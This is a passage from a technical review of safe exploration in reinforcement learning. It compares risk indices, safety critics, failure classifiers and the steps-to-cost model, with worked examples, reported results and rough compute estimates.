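Familiar states can be dangerous too. After the imitation phase, García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance in the car's steering and set $\sigma$ to zero, so the agent did no deliberate exploring. The car kept hitting the wall. The stored actions had been safe with the old steering but now led to different places, and the distance calculation doesn't account for that change.

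A larger memory doesn't guarantee safety either. In the helicopter task, García and Fernández first stored every state from 100 episodes of the baseline, about 600,000 in all. An agent that copied the action from the nearest stored state crashed continuously, because small differences from the baseline's actions added up until the helicopter was in states far from any stored example.

The index also produces false alarms, such as rating an empty stretch of car park as risky because the car has never been there. False alarms only slow learning, whereas a late alarm can cause an accident. García and Fernández point out in their survey that methods of this kind judge the current state, when it may already be too late to react. For example, a car can be moving too fast to stop by the time it leaves familiar ground.

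The choice of distance also matters. The car's state combines a position in metres with an angle in radians, so the result depends on how the designer scales them. García and Fernández acknowledge that straight-line distance is unsuitable for many problems, and they chose tasks where it was known to work.

Some methods that use neural networks still treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. Eisele and colleagues' 2026 method measures unfamiliarity by the uncertainty of a learned dynamics model instead of the distance to stored states, and it counts entering an uncertain region as a failure.

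### The lowest reward still to come

Hans and colleagues' safety function comes closer to measuring danger. It estimates the lowest single reward the agent would receive if it took action $a$ and then let a backup policy take over. The function uses the lowest reward rather than the total because a run of good rewards would otherwise offset a fatal one. As it runs, the agent records the lowest reward that follows each action once the backup is in control, then fits a quadratic surface to these records to estimate the values for actions it has not tried. An action is acceptable if its estimate is no lower than the safety threshold, which is −1 for the gas turbine.

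Under the turbine's formulas, two states with fuel at 0.95, one with humming at 0.3 and the other at 0.5, both earn a reward of about 3.6. If the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming keeps growing until fuel reaches one half. From 0.3, the reward falls no lower than about −0.1, so the turbine survives. From 0.5, the turbine fails at the seventh step, when the reward drops below −1, and the reward eventually reaches about −2. An index based on distance would probably treat the two starting states as neighbours, but an accurate safety function clearly separates them seven steps before the failure.

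Hans and colleagues tried two backup policies. One was a simple rule that lowers the fuel whenever it is above 0.4 and raises it otherwise. The other came from 324 recorded transitions of a teacher, using a modified value function:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'}\,\min\Big[R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big]$$

This is the lowest reward still to come if the agent does its best to keep that reward high.

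To avoid moving far from safety, the agent explores by levels. The starting state is level 0, and a state discovered by an exploratory action is one level higher than the state before it. States discovered while the backup policy is in control get the current level. The agent tries every acceptable action at one level before moving to the next.

The agent made no fatal transitions in either experiment and explored large parts of the safely reachable area in both. The better of two learning methods then used the collected data to find policies with an average reward of 1.166, the optimum. The agent explored less with the learned backup policy because that policy was weaker, which made more actions look unsafe. The safety function therefore depends on the quality of the backup policy as well as on the state.

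The test problem was easy, with two state variables, three actions and no randomness. Taking the minimum over all possible next states works well there, but in a random environment a rare bad outcome can dominate the estimate. Law describes an experiment in which Gaskett tested a related worst-case method on a slippery cliff. The agent learned to jump off immediately, because its estimates treated a fall as inevitable and each step before the fall added a penalty. Exploration by levels is also exhaustive, and in their survey García and Fernández consider it computationally intractable for large problems. Hans and colleagues leave open how to estimate the safety function's errors, though an overestimate could let the agent take a fatal action.

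Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, object that Hans and colleagues' method and PI-SRL both need a controller that someone already trusts. They also describe Hans and colleagues' safety function as known in advance, although it is learned from data. Their own method divides the state space into tiles, works out which tiles each action could lead to, and scores the action by how well the agent has explored those tiles or by any danger warnings it has received about them. This removes the need for a backup policy, but the designer must supply limits on how the system can respond to each action. If those limits are loose, the range of possible next states grows with every step, and the scores become less informative.

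## Predicting failure directly from past episodes

An agent can also measure danger from recorded failures, without a trusted controller or known limits on how the system responds. If nine of the last ten episodes that passed through a state ended in a fall, the state is dangerous, and the agent can learn this without predicting any future state. The methods below all fit a function to such records, so they need some failures to have already happened. They differ in what the function outputs and how they use it.

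### Failure probability as a value function

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a state $x$ as the probability that an agent starting there and following policy $\pi$ ever enters an error state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P\big(\exists i:\ x_i \in \Phi \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the set of error states, and entering one ends the episode. An agent can use the same algorithms it uses for reward to learn the risk, which is the probability $q$ that an episode ends in an error state. It needs a second signal, a cost of 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 at all other times. An episode's total cost is then 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost, without discounting, equals the risk. The agent does not need to know any transition probabilities.

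Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. A large negative reward for explosions would teach the agent to avoid them, but the resulting values would mix the plant's yield with the penalty, so nobody could tell from them how likely an explosion is. With a separate risk estimate, the operator can set a limit $\omega$ on that probability. The algorithm maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the usual value and $\rho$ is the estimated risk, and raises the weight $\xi$ until the risk exceeds $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki used it to control a feed tank with random inflows. Unlike an earlier solution to that problem, theirs doesn't assume linear dynamics or Gaussian inflows, but it isn't guaranteed to converge when states are continuous.

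### A safety critic on three states

A safety critic is this risk estimate with an action and usually a discount added. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it recursively:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if $s_t$ is an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The value of an unsafe state is 1, and later steps add nothing because the episode has ended. The value of any other state is $\gamma$ times the average value one step later. A neural network learns the function from stored transitions by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

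Consider a walking robot that can be steady, leaning or fallen. A steady robot stays steady with probability 0.9 and starts to lean with probability 0.1. A leaning robot can stride on, which leads to a fall half the time, or brace, which leads to a fall 10% of the time. Otherwise it becomes steady again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic settles at these values:

| State and action | If the policy always strides | If the policy always braces |
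|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Leaning, stride | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Leaning, brace | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Suppose all values start at zero and the policy always strides. After one round of updates, striding while leaning has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and striding while steady is still at zero. After the next round, striding while steady has a value of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.04. Further rounds raise both values until they settle at 0.57 for leaning and 0.27 for steady. The updates spread the warning backwards from the fall to the states before it.

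Without the discount, every entry in the table would be 1, because a robot that walks forever will eventually fall under either policy. The discount keeps the estimates informative, but they are no longer plain probabilities. A fall that is certain to happen in 50 steps gets a value of only 0.005.

The table also shows that a safety critic's estimate depends on the policy as well as the state. Bracing has the same 10% chance of an immediate fall in both columns, but its value is twice as high in the first because the robot goes back to striding afterwards. An agent that learned its critic under one policy and uses it under another can therefore badly misjudge the risk, even if the environment has not changed.

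In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, a recovery policy takes control when the critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The recovery policy is either learned or plans with a dynamics model. Both the critic and the recovery policy are pretrained on recorded violations, which people can collect under supervision before the task begins.

The handover complicates training because the task policy proposes one action and the robot carries out another. If the program stored only the executed action, the task policy would never learn what its proposals lead to and might keep making the same dangerous one. The program therefore stores the proposed action together with the outcome of the recovery action. The task policy then learns that dangerous proposals lead to the states the recovery policy steers toward, which are usually not the ones that earn reward.

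### Filtering actions

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use the critic as a filter in an algorithm called SQRL. The filtered policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\,|\,s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a\,|\,s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In practice the program samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk of failure exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, and picks one of the rest, favouring those to which the policy assigns higher probability. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it unable to collect much reward for the rest of the episode.

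SQRL first trains the critic where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot, and then uses it while the agent learns a harder task. Data from early in training can make the critic overestimate risk, because a random policy often takes a reckless action after a sensible one. In the three-state example, a critic trained on a striding robot gives bracing a value of 0.31. With a threshold of 0.3, the leaning robot would have no acceptable action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's data with the filter on, so that more cautious behaviour follows each cautious action and the estimate for bracing falls towards 0.15. During pre-training they also choose actions whose risk is just below the threshold, because these give the most information about where the boundary lies.

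In a simulated test of SQRL, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to reach 0.4. An unfiltered learner fell about three times as often. In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava 1% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 made the agent take more risk, crossing between the pits instead of walking around them. When a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the unfiltered learner became better at the task.

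A theorem guarantees that every policy tried during the new task stays within the risk limit, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, the pre-training data must cover every state and action the agent will meet later, and every transition into failure must have either zero probability or a probability above $\epsilon$. Every non-failure state must also have an action that leads to another non-failure state, which means that a system without randomness can have no irrecoverable states.

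### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic is least reliable for actions that the agent has rarely taken, and an estimate that is too low there can lead straight to an accident. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately push the estimates up. They add this term to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

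$D$ is the recorded data. Minimising the term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions that are common in the data. If the values are stored in a table, setting the derivative to zero shows how large the change is:

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\,|\,s)}{\beta(a\,|\,s)} - 1\right)$$

where $y$ is the ordinary target and $\beta$ is the share of each action in the data for that state. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and there are two actions. The policy now takes one of them 60% of the time, but it makes up only 20% of the data, so its estimate rises by 0.2. The other makes up 80% of the data, and its estimate falls by 0.05. On average over the policy's choices, the risk estimate is 0.1 too high. The extra caution is therefore concentrated where the policy has moved away from its past experience, and a well-tried action can even look slightly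 safer than it is.

Before each step, the program draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk among those below a threshold:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

Here $\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous batch. If the agent failed more often than allowed in that batch, the threshold is negative. No predicted failure probability can be below it, so the agent takes the least risky action it can find.

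In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward over four runs with different random seeds. It needs only a signal that a failure has happened, so it cannot avoid failures altogether. Even with $\chi = 0$, there were quite a few failures at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each.

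Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. The bound is $\chi$ plus the sampling error, minus an amount that grows with the average overestimate, plus this term for the change in the policy:

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ limits how much one update can change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in estimated risk at any state. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the term is about 140, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a $\delta$ of about five billionths. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the bound is.

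### Labelling the steps before a failure

A safety critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states, so an error in one state's estimate can spread to others. Supervised learning avoids this by labeling the steps that led to each recorded failure and training an ordinary classifier on the labels.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of agents forgetting about danger. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, the states near that catastrophe disappear from its recent data. The network gradually forgets what it learned about those states, and the agent returns to them. In one test, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. A standard deep Q-network learned to stay away from the edge but later switched to always walking uphill.

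Their method, *intrinsic fear*, keeps a separate memory of danger. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last $k$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. A classifier $F$ trains on equal numbers from both, and the agent's learning target becomes

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, all agents stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a short look-back was unreliable. In the bad runs, $F$ rose only in the last five moves before a failure, when the pole could no longer be saved, so Lipton and colleagues increased $k$ to 20. On three Atari games, the agents earned more reward than standard ones. They lost fewer lives in *Asteroids* but about as many in *Seaquest*, possibly because they learned to sacrifice lives for points.

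Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states helps the classifier keep recognizing rare events, but its output is no longer the actual probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe follows within $k$ steps in 1% of states. A state with this average risk then gets $F = 0.5$, and one with a 10% risk gets 0.92. A penalty based on $F$ can still work because $\lambda$ is adjustable, but a designer who used $F$ as a filter with a 10% threshold would forbid far more than intended.

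Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in danger states and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the bound is 0.4, or 40% of the highest possible reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the best policy stays well away from danger, which isn't the case for a car that has to drive close to other cars.

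With intrinsic fear, the agent must still experience catastrophes to fill its danger buffer. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead show the agent a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour and penalise it when its own recent images resemble them. In a simulated sidewalk task, the agent avoided fatal states without having to experience them. The threshold at which the fear response starts strongly affects the agent's behaviour, some of which the researchers compare to anxiety disorders.

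### A classifier without safe examples

An episode that ended well does not prove that its states were safe, since the agent may have been lucky. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) therefore do not label anything as safe. Their classifier compares state-action pairs from failed episodes with pairs drawn from all episodes.

Suppose a pair occurred in 100 episodes and 25 of them failed. It appears 25 times in the first group and 100 times in the second, so an ideal classifier outputs $F = 25/125 = 0.2$. The true chance of failure is 25/100, and the program can recover it from $F$:

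$$p = \frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.25$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so $F$ cannot exceed 0.5. Zhang and Guo rescale the classifier's output to this range. The formula also requires the two groups to keep their natural proportions. If one episode in ten fails but the program trains on equal numbers from each group, $p$ comes out ten times too high, up to the cap of 1.

The derivation uses all pairs from failed episodes, but the published pseudocode stores only the last pair before each failure. The classifier therefore learns to recognize the final step before a failure, and any earlier warning depends on earlier states looking similar to the final one.

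The agent subtracts $\lambda p$ from its reward and ends the episode when $p$ exceeds 0.9. Ending an episode is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot a person or device has to catch the machine. To calculate how large $\lambda$ must be, Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises linearly during a failed episode. If risk starts at 0.1 and the agent fails at step 100, risk passes 0.9 at about step 88. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, their formula then requires $\lambda > 15$.

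The linear assumption does not fit a robot that walks normally and then stumbles. If the robot's risk stays low and passes 0.9 only at step 95, the same formula requires $\lambda > 37$, so a penalty chosen under that assumption could be less than half the necessary size. The method nevertheless performed about as well as the model-based SMBPO on simulated robots.

### Failing where it does no harm

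Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, first let the agent fail in a harmless practice area. The agent spent 4,000 episodes in a 10 by 10 grid with one obstacle that moved up and down. The program labelled a state as dangerous if a collision followed within two steps. It then trained a classifier on the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them.

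The best classifier, a support vector machine, was right 92% of the time. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.83 with data from Q-learning and 0.77 with data from SARSA, a similar algorithm. If the score is for the dangerous class, 0.83 means about 20 correct alarms and 8 errors per 100 states.

The agent then learned to reach a goal in three new 15 by 15 grids. Whenever the classifier signalled danger, a hand-written policy took over and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs:

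| Grid | Q-learning | Q-learning with classifier | SARSA | SARSA with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with the classifier also reached the goal more often in every grid. The classifier probably transferred well because its inputs describe the obstacle relative to the agent, so they mean the same thing in any grid. But only the hand-written policy could use the "do nothing" action, so some of the improvement may come from being able to wait. The method also needs a practice area with the same dynamics, which Entezami and colleagues acknowledge may not be feasible for complex real environments.

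### Predicting the number of steps to a failure

A label such as "failure within 20 steps" treats a fall at the next step and a fall 20 steps away in the same way. The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues keeps the difference. At the end of each episode, the program labels every state with the number of actions that followed before an unsafe state, written $\delta(s)$. If the episode had no unsafe state, every label equals the safety horizon $H_s$, which is 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. A neural network outputs a probability $S_t(s)$ for each number of steps $t$, and training minimises

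$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H_s} \mathbb{1}[\delta(s) = t]\,\log S_t(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for the correct number of steps and 0 for all others, so the loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct number. The loss is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and 0.22 if it was 0.8.

To keep the output short, the network groups the steps into bins of four, so a horizon of 40 gives ten numbers. Suppose the agent visited a state ten times. Three visits led to a failure after 1 to 4 steps, two led to one after 5 to 8 steps, and five led to no failure. The loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.3 for the first bin, 0.2 for the second and 0.5 for the last.

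The program appends these numbers to the state the policy receives. When the state is a camera image, it appends them to the features a network extracts from the image.

A safety critic can give the same discounted value to states that call for different actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives 0.35 both to a state that always leads to a fall in ten steps and to a state with a 39% chance of a fall at the next step and no danger afterwards. The steps-to-cost model puts its probability in different bins for the two states, so the policy can learn to respond differently.

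The model also depends on the policies that produced its data. Training it only on episodes from the current policy would require many new episodes to cover the state space, while training it on all past episodes would make its estimates partly reflect the agent's clumsy early behaviour. Mani and colleagues compromise with a fixed-size buffer that drops the oldest episodes first. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), a follow-up that applies the model to driving, uses a separate safety buffer meant to draw on the entire history of safety-relevant experience.

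### Results of the steps-to-cost model

Mani and colleagues added the model to several existing algorithms. One was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost within its limit at every policy update. In the hand task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen, and dropping it counts as a failure. In the driving task, each collision adds to the cost. In the navigation task, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The figures are averages over five seeds, with their spread:

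| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand: failures during training | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Hand: final return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 |
| Driving: success rate | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| Navigation: final return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| Navigation: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |

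Failures in the hand task fell by 28%, and cost in the driving task fell by 26%. If the spreads are standard deviations, both differences are about four times their standard error and are unlikely to be chance. The driving success rate had the largest improvement, but it also varied so much between runs that the difference is only about 2.4 standard errors. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With a spread of 0.34 around an average of 0.47, some runs must have learned to drive far better than others.

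The results for the other algorithms are similar but less consistent. With CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, driving success rose from 0.22 to 0.53, but the total cost hardly changed (2,966 against 2,889). With a third algorithm, TRPO-PID, success rose only from 0.076 to 0.12, with a spread of 0.29.

In navigation, the model improved return much more than safety. With colour images instead of distance readings, CPO's return rose from 2.5 to 8.1, and its cost per 100 steps fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Mani and colleagues report cost reductions of 20% to 30% for the three kinds of sensor they tried. These percentages match the reduction in the cost above 1 per 100 steps. The total cost fell by only 7% to 15%, and no agent got down to 1 per 100 steps.

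One experiment compared three safety inputs to CPO to test whether a single number would have been enough. The first was the expected chance of failure under the current policy, which did not help because CPO already learns a cost critic that contains the same information. A distribution over steps learned only from the current policy did help, and one learned from recent policies as well helped most. The extra detail and the broader data therefore both seem to matter. The experiment did not include a single number learned from the broader data, so it does not show how much the distribution adds when the data are the same.

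To test transfer, they trained the model in a button-pressing task and reused it in the navigation task. With the model frozen, a new policy learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. Its final performance was worse than that of an agent that trained its own model from scratch, because the hazards in the two tasks are distributed differently. Fine-tuning the transferred model closed this gap and still brought costs under control sooner. The frozen model also worked with cost limits different from the one in the first task, which makes sense because the number of steps to a hazard does not depend on how many hits the designer allows.

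The model cannot distinguish a danger beyond the safety horizon from no danger. In the driving task, results improved as the horizon increased to about 50 steps, then levelled off.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A classifier that has seen few failures will miss many hazards. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned cost classifier for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze had identified 20% to 30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps. It needed about 500,000 training steps to become competent. If one training step corresponds to one step of the robot, 500,000 steps would take about 17 hours at the pace of Lupu and colleagues' small walking robot, which learns to walk in about one hour.

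Missing failures also distort the labels. If an episode reaches its time limit while the robot is already toppling, Mani and colleagues' rule labels all of its states as safe. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), whose agents learn to reach goals using only a signal that an episode ended in failure, also treats a period without an observed failure as survived. But it corrects a related bias. Recording stops at a failure, so a learner that compares only the futures it observed will overrate risky states, because it ignores the futures that failure cut off. Including the missing share of futures in the calculation improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks.

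False alarms become a bigger problem as dangerous states get rarer. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of dangerous states and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 1% of all states are dangerous, about 84% of its alarms are false. The agent then spends much of its time avoiding or recovering from states that are safe.

With a filter, a false alarm can also become permanent, because an agent that never takes a blocked action never collects the data that would correct the estimate. When the filter misses a danger, the agent eventually fails, and the data from that failure corrects the estimate. Strict enough penalties can have a similar effect to false alarms. In the hand task, plain CPO with a cost limit of 0.01 learned not to move. Mani and colleagues also tried resetting a standard agent to help it recover from its bad early experiences, but this caused many more failures and hardly improved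 performance.

Recent filters try to intervene early without blocking more than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains an ensemble of critics to predict whether a robot will stay upright for a fixed number of time steps, and relies on the more pessimistic estimates. The filter changes the policy's action as little as possible instead of rejecting it, and the policy learns to anticipate these changes. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method reduced catastrophic failures under noise, pushes and changes of terrain while keeping reward competitive.

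*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a safety critic to options, which are actions that last for several steps. In a simulated town, the agent had to keep out of a military zone and away from a school during school hours. With a critic that learned during the task, the agent committed 87% and 83% fewer violations than with the two other methods that consistently solved the task. With a critic trained beforehand, it committed almost none, which suggests that most of the remaining violations happened while the critic was still learning what to avoid.

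## What a learned model costs in data, computing and assumptions

Each training run of SMBPO, the algorithm that simulates ten steps ahead and penalises the failures it predicts, took up to 72 hours on a single graphics card. Thomas and colleagues used an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a TITAN Xp or a TITAN RTX, all released in 2017 or 2018, so a current card would need less time. They give no training time for the model-free methods they compared with SMBPO, so it's unclear how much of the 72 hours is due to the model.

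Other published figures are narrower. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports how many environment steps per second its algorithm, SOOPER, runs in training, and finds no significant slowdown compared with other methods that also train with a learned model. This shows only that SOOPER's safety check adds little computing time once the model exists. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL's planner needs more computation than a purely model-free method, even with an efficient implementation. Bohlinger and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to walk in eight minutes with a model-free method, but with a newer algorithm and on a different task.

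### Counting the arithmetic

Papers that give no training times often still describe their networks and training schedules, which is enough for a rough count. The following figures are illustrative, not measured, and assume a state of 60 numbers and an action of two numbers.

The dynamics model has the shape that Thananjeyan and colleagues used for the planner in Recovery RL: five networks, each with three hidden layers of 200 units. A layer that turns $n$ numbers into $m$ has $nm + m$ parameters. Each network takes in 62 numbers and outputs a mean and a variance for each of the 60 state variables, so it has

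$$12{,}600 + 40{,}200 + 40{,}200 + 24{,}120 = 117{,}120$$

parameters, and the five together have about 586,000. Recovery RL's safety critic has two hidden layers of 256 units and exists in two copies, of which the program uses the more pessimistic estimate. That makes about 164,000 parameters. The steps-to-cost network of Mani and colleagues has two layers of 64 units and, with a horizon of 80 steps in bins of four, 20 outputs. It has about 9,400.

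Training on one example takes roughly three multiplications per parameter, one for the prediction and two for the corrections. SMBPO updates its model 2,000 times every 250 environment steps, or eight times per step, using 256 examples per update. Recovery RL updates its critic after every step, using 1,000 examples. In the table, we assume that the steps-to-cost network is updated every 100 steps using 5,000 examples, based on the shorter update interval and the largest batch that Mani and colleagues report.

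| Network | Parameters | Examples per environment step | Multiplications per environment step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dynamics networks | 586,000 | 2,048 for each network | 3.6 billion |
| Safety critic, two copies | 164,000 | 1,000 for each copy | 490 million |
| Steps-to-cost network | 9,400 | 50 | 1.4 million |

How much computing a risk index saves depends on the index. On these assumptions, the dynamics model needs about 2,600 times as much training arithmetic as the steps-to-cost network, but only about seven times as much as the safety critic.

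Most of the 72 hours probably goes into using the dynamics model rather than fitting it. After every real step, SMBPO generates new ten-step rollouts from the model and trains the policy and value function on them. At ten trillion operations per second, close to the peak speed of the older cards, the fitting for a million environment steps would take about twelve minutes (counting each multiplication and its addition as two operations). Small networks run far below peak speed, but even a thirtyfold slowdown gives only six hours. Gaussian processes are different, because the computation needed to fit them grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

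### Delay before each action

A policy trained by SMBPO doesn't consult the dynamics model when it acts, so the model adds no delay on the robot. A planner does. Recovery RL's planner tries 400 action sequences, keeps the best 40, searches again around them, and does this five times. It looks between 5 and 15 steps ahead, depending on the task. The number of predictions for one action is

$$\text{candidates} \times \text{rounds} \times \text{particles} \times \text{horizon}$$

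where the particles are repeated simulations of the same action sequence, which show how much the outcome varies. With one particle per sequence, this gives between 10,000 and 30,000 predictions. With 20 particles, it would be between 200,000 and 600,000. SafeDreamer's planner, with 500 sequences, six rounds and 15 steps, makes about 45,000. A risk index on its own needs one evaluation of one network, or two for a critic with two copies.

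Recovery RL's planner also needs the safety critic. It looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk, and the critic estimates the risk at every predicted state, so the planner evaluates the critic as many times as the model.

With the illustrative networks above, 30,000 predictions take about 3.5 billion multiplications, or 0.35 seconds on a processor that does ten billion per second. The race car on which SOOPER learned acts 60 times per second, which leaves 0.017 seconds per action. A graphics card can simulate all 400 sequences at the same time, but it has to compute the steps of each rollout in order and finish one round before starting the next. Five rounds of 15 steps make 75 predictions in a row, each of which would have to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, and a larger card wouldn't speed them up much.

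Latyshev and colleagues kept SPOWL's planning horizon at three steps because planning time rises steeply with its length. Recovery RL keeps a longer horizon but runs the planner only when the critic predicts danger. If that happens in 2% of steps, the planner's average falls from 30,000 predictions per step to 600. The longest delay stays the same, but it comes when the robot is in danger and has the least time to wait.

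### What the model saves

Imagined examples make up 90% of those used in SMBPO's training, and they let the policy train much more on each real step. This share does not mean that the agent needs only a tenth as many real steps, because imagined examples contain only what the model has already learned from real ones.

Latyshev and colleagues gave every method five million real steps. In a task where a simple simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, SPOWL, which has a world model, earned a return of 26.9, compared with 8.5 to 19.2 for four model-free setups. SafeDreamer, which also has a world model, earned 12.0. So a learned model can make better use of the same data, but it doesn't always. The comparison doesn't show whether the model-free methods could have matched SPOWL with more steps, or how many they would have needed.

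Learning in fewer steps and committing fewer violations are separate benefits. When Thomas and colleagues ran SMBPO without its penalty for unsafe states, it needed about as few steps to learn but committed more violations. The agent learns to avoid accidents that the model predicts only if the program marks them as bad.

A fair count of violations also includes the initial data collection, when SMBPO acts at random and ActSafe's image-based agents ignore safety.

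### What someone has to know beforehand

SMBPO has to check the states its model predicts for failure, whereas a safety critic or a steps-to-cost network needs only a signal that a failure has just happened. The difference matters when failure depends on something the model doesn't predict. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the robot's observations in their four-legged and humanoid tasks because those forces are hard to model. This did no harm because they defined failure as a fall, but an engineer who wanted to forbid hard impacts could not have checked for them in that model's predictions.

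On a real surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a separate neural network to detect collisions from the robot's internal readings and joint positions. Their method, Recovery RL, learned from camera images and needed the detector only to label what had happened. A program that used the same detector on imagined states would need a model that predicts the detector's inputs as well as the images.

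Theorems about learned models ask for more. Besides a safe prior policy, SOOPER's safety proof requires known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. It also prescribes how much to add to the predicted cost for each unit of model uncertainty:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

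Here $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the kernel, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the confidence interval and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the result is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the predicted cost of every step. With a total cost budget of 5, the prior policy would be in control nearly all the time. In practice, someone has to choose the value of $\lambda$.

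Some of the proof's assumptions matter less in practice. The proof covers Gaussian noise added to the next state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also tested uniform noise of up to 0.25 on actions that range from −1 to 1, and this noise affects the state in a more complicated way. SOOPER still stayed within its cost limit in all five simulated tasks, although its prior policies had trained without this noise. A sufficiently cautious prior policy seems to matter more than the form of the noise.

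As with the race car, that caution depends on an engineer's knowledge. For the simulated tasks, someone had to decide which physical properties, such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor, could differ from the real system and by how much.

### The hidden costs of a risk index

A network with 9,400 parameters looks almost free next to a dynamics model, but most of an index's costs lie outside the network. The first is the supply of failures. Recovery RL's critic trained on these records before the task began:

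| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
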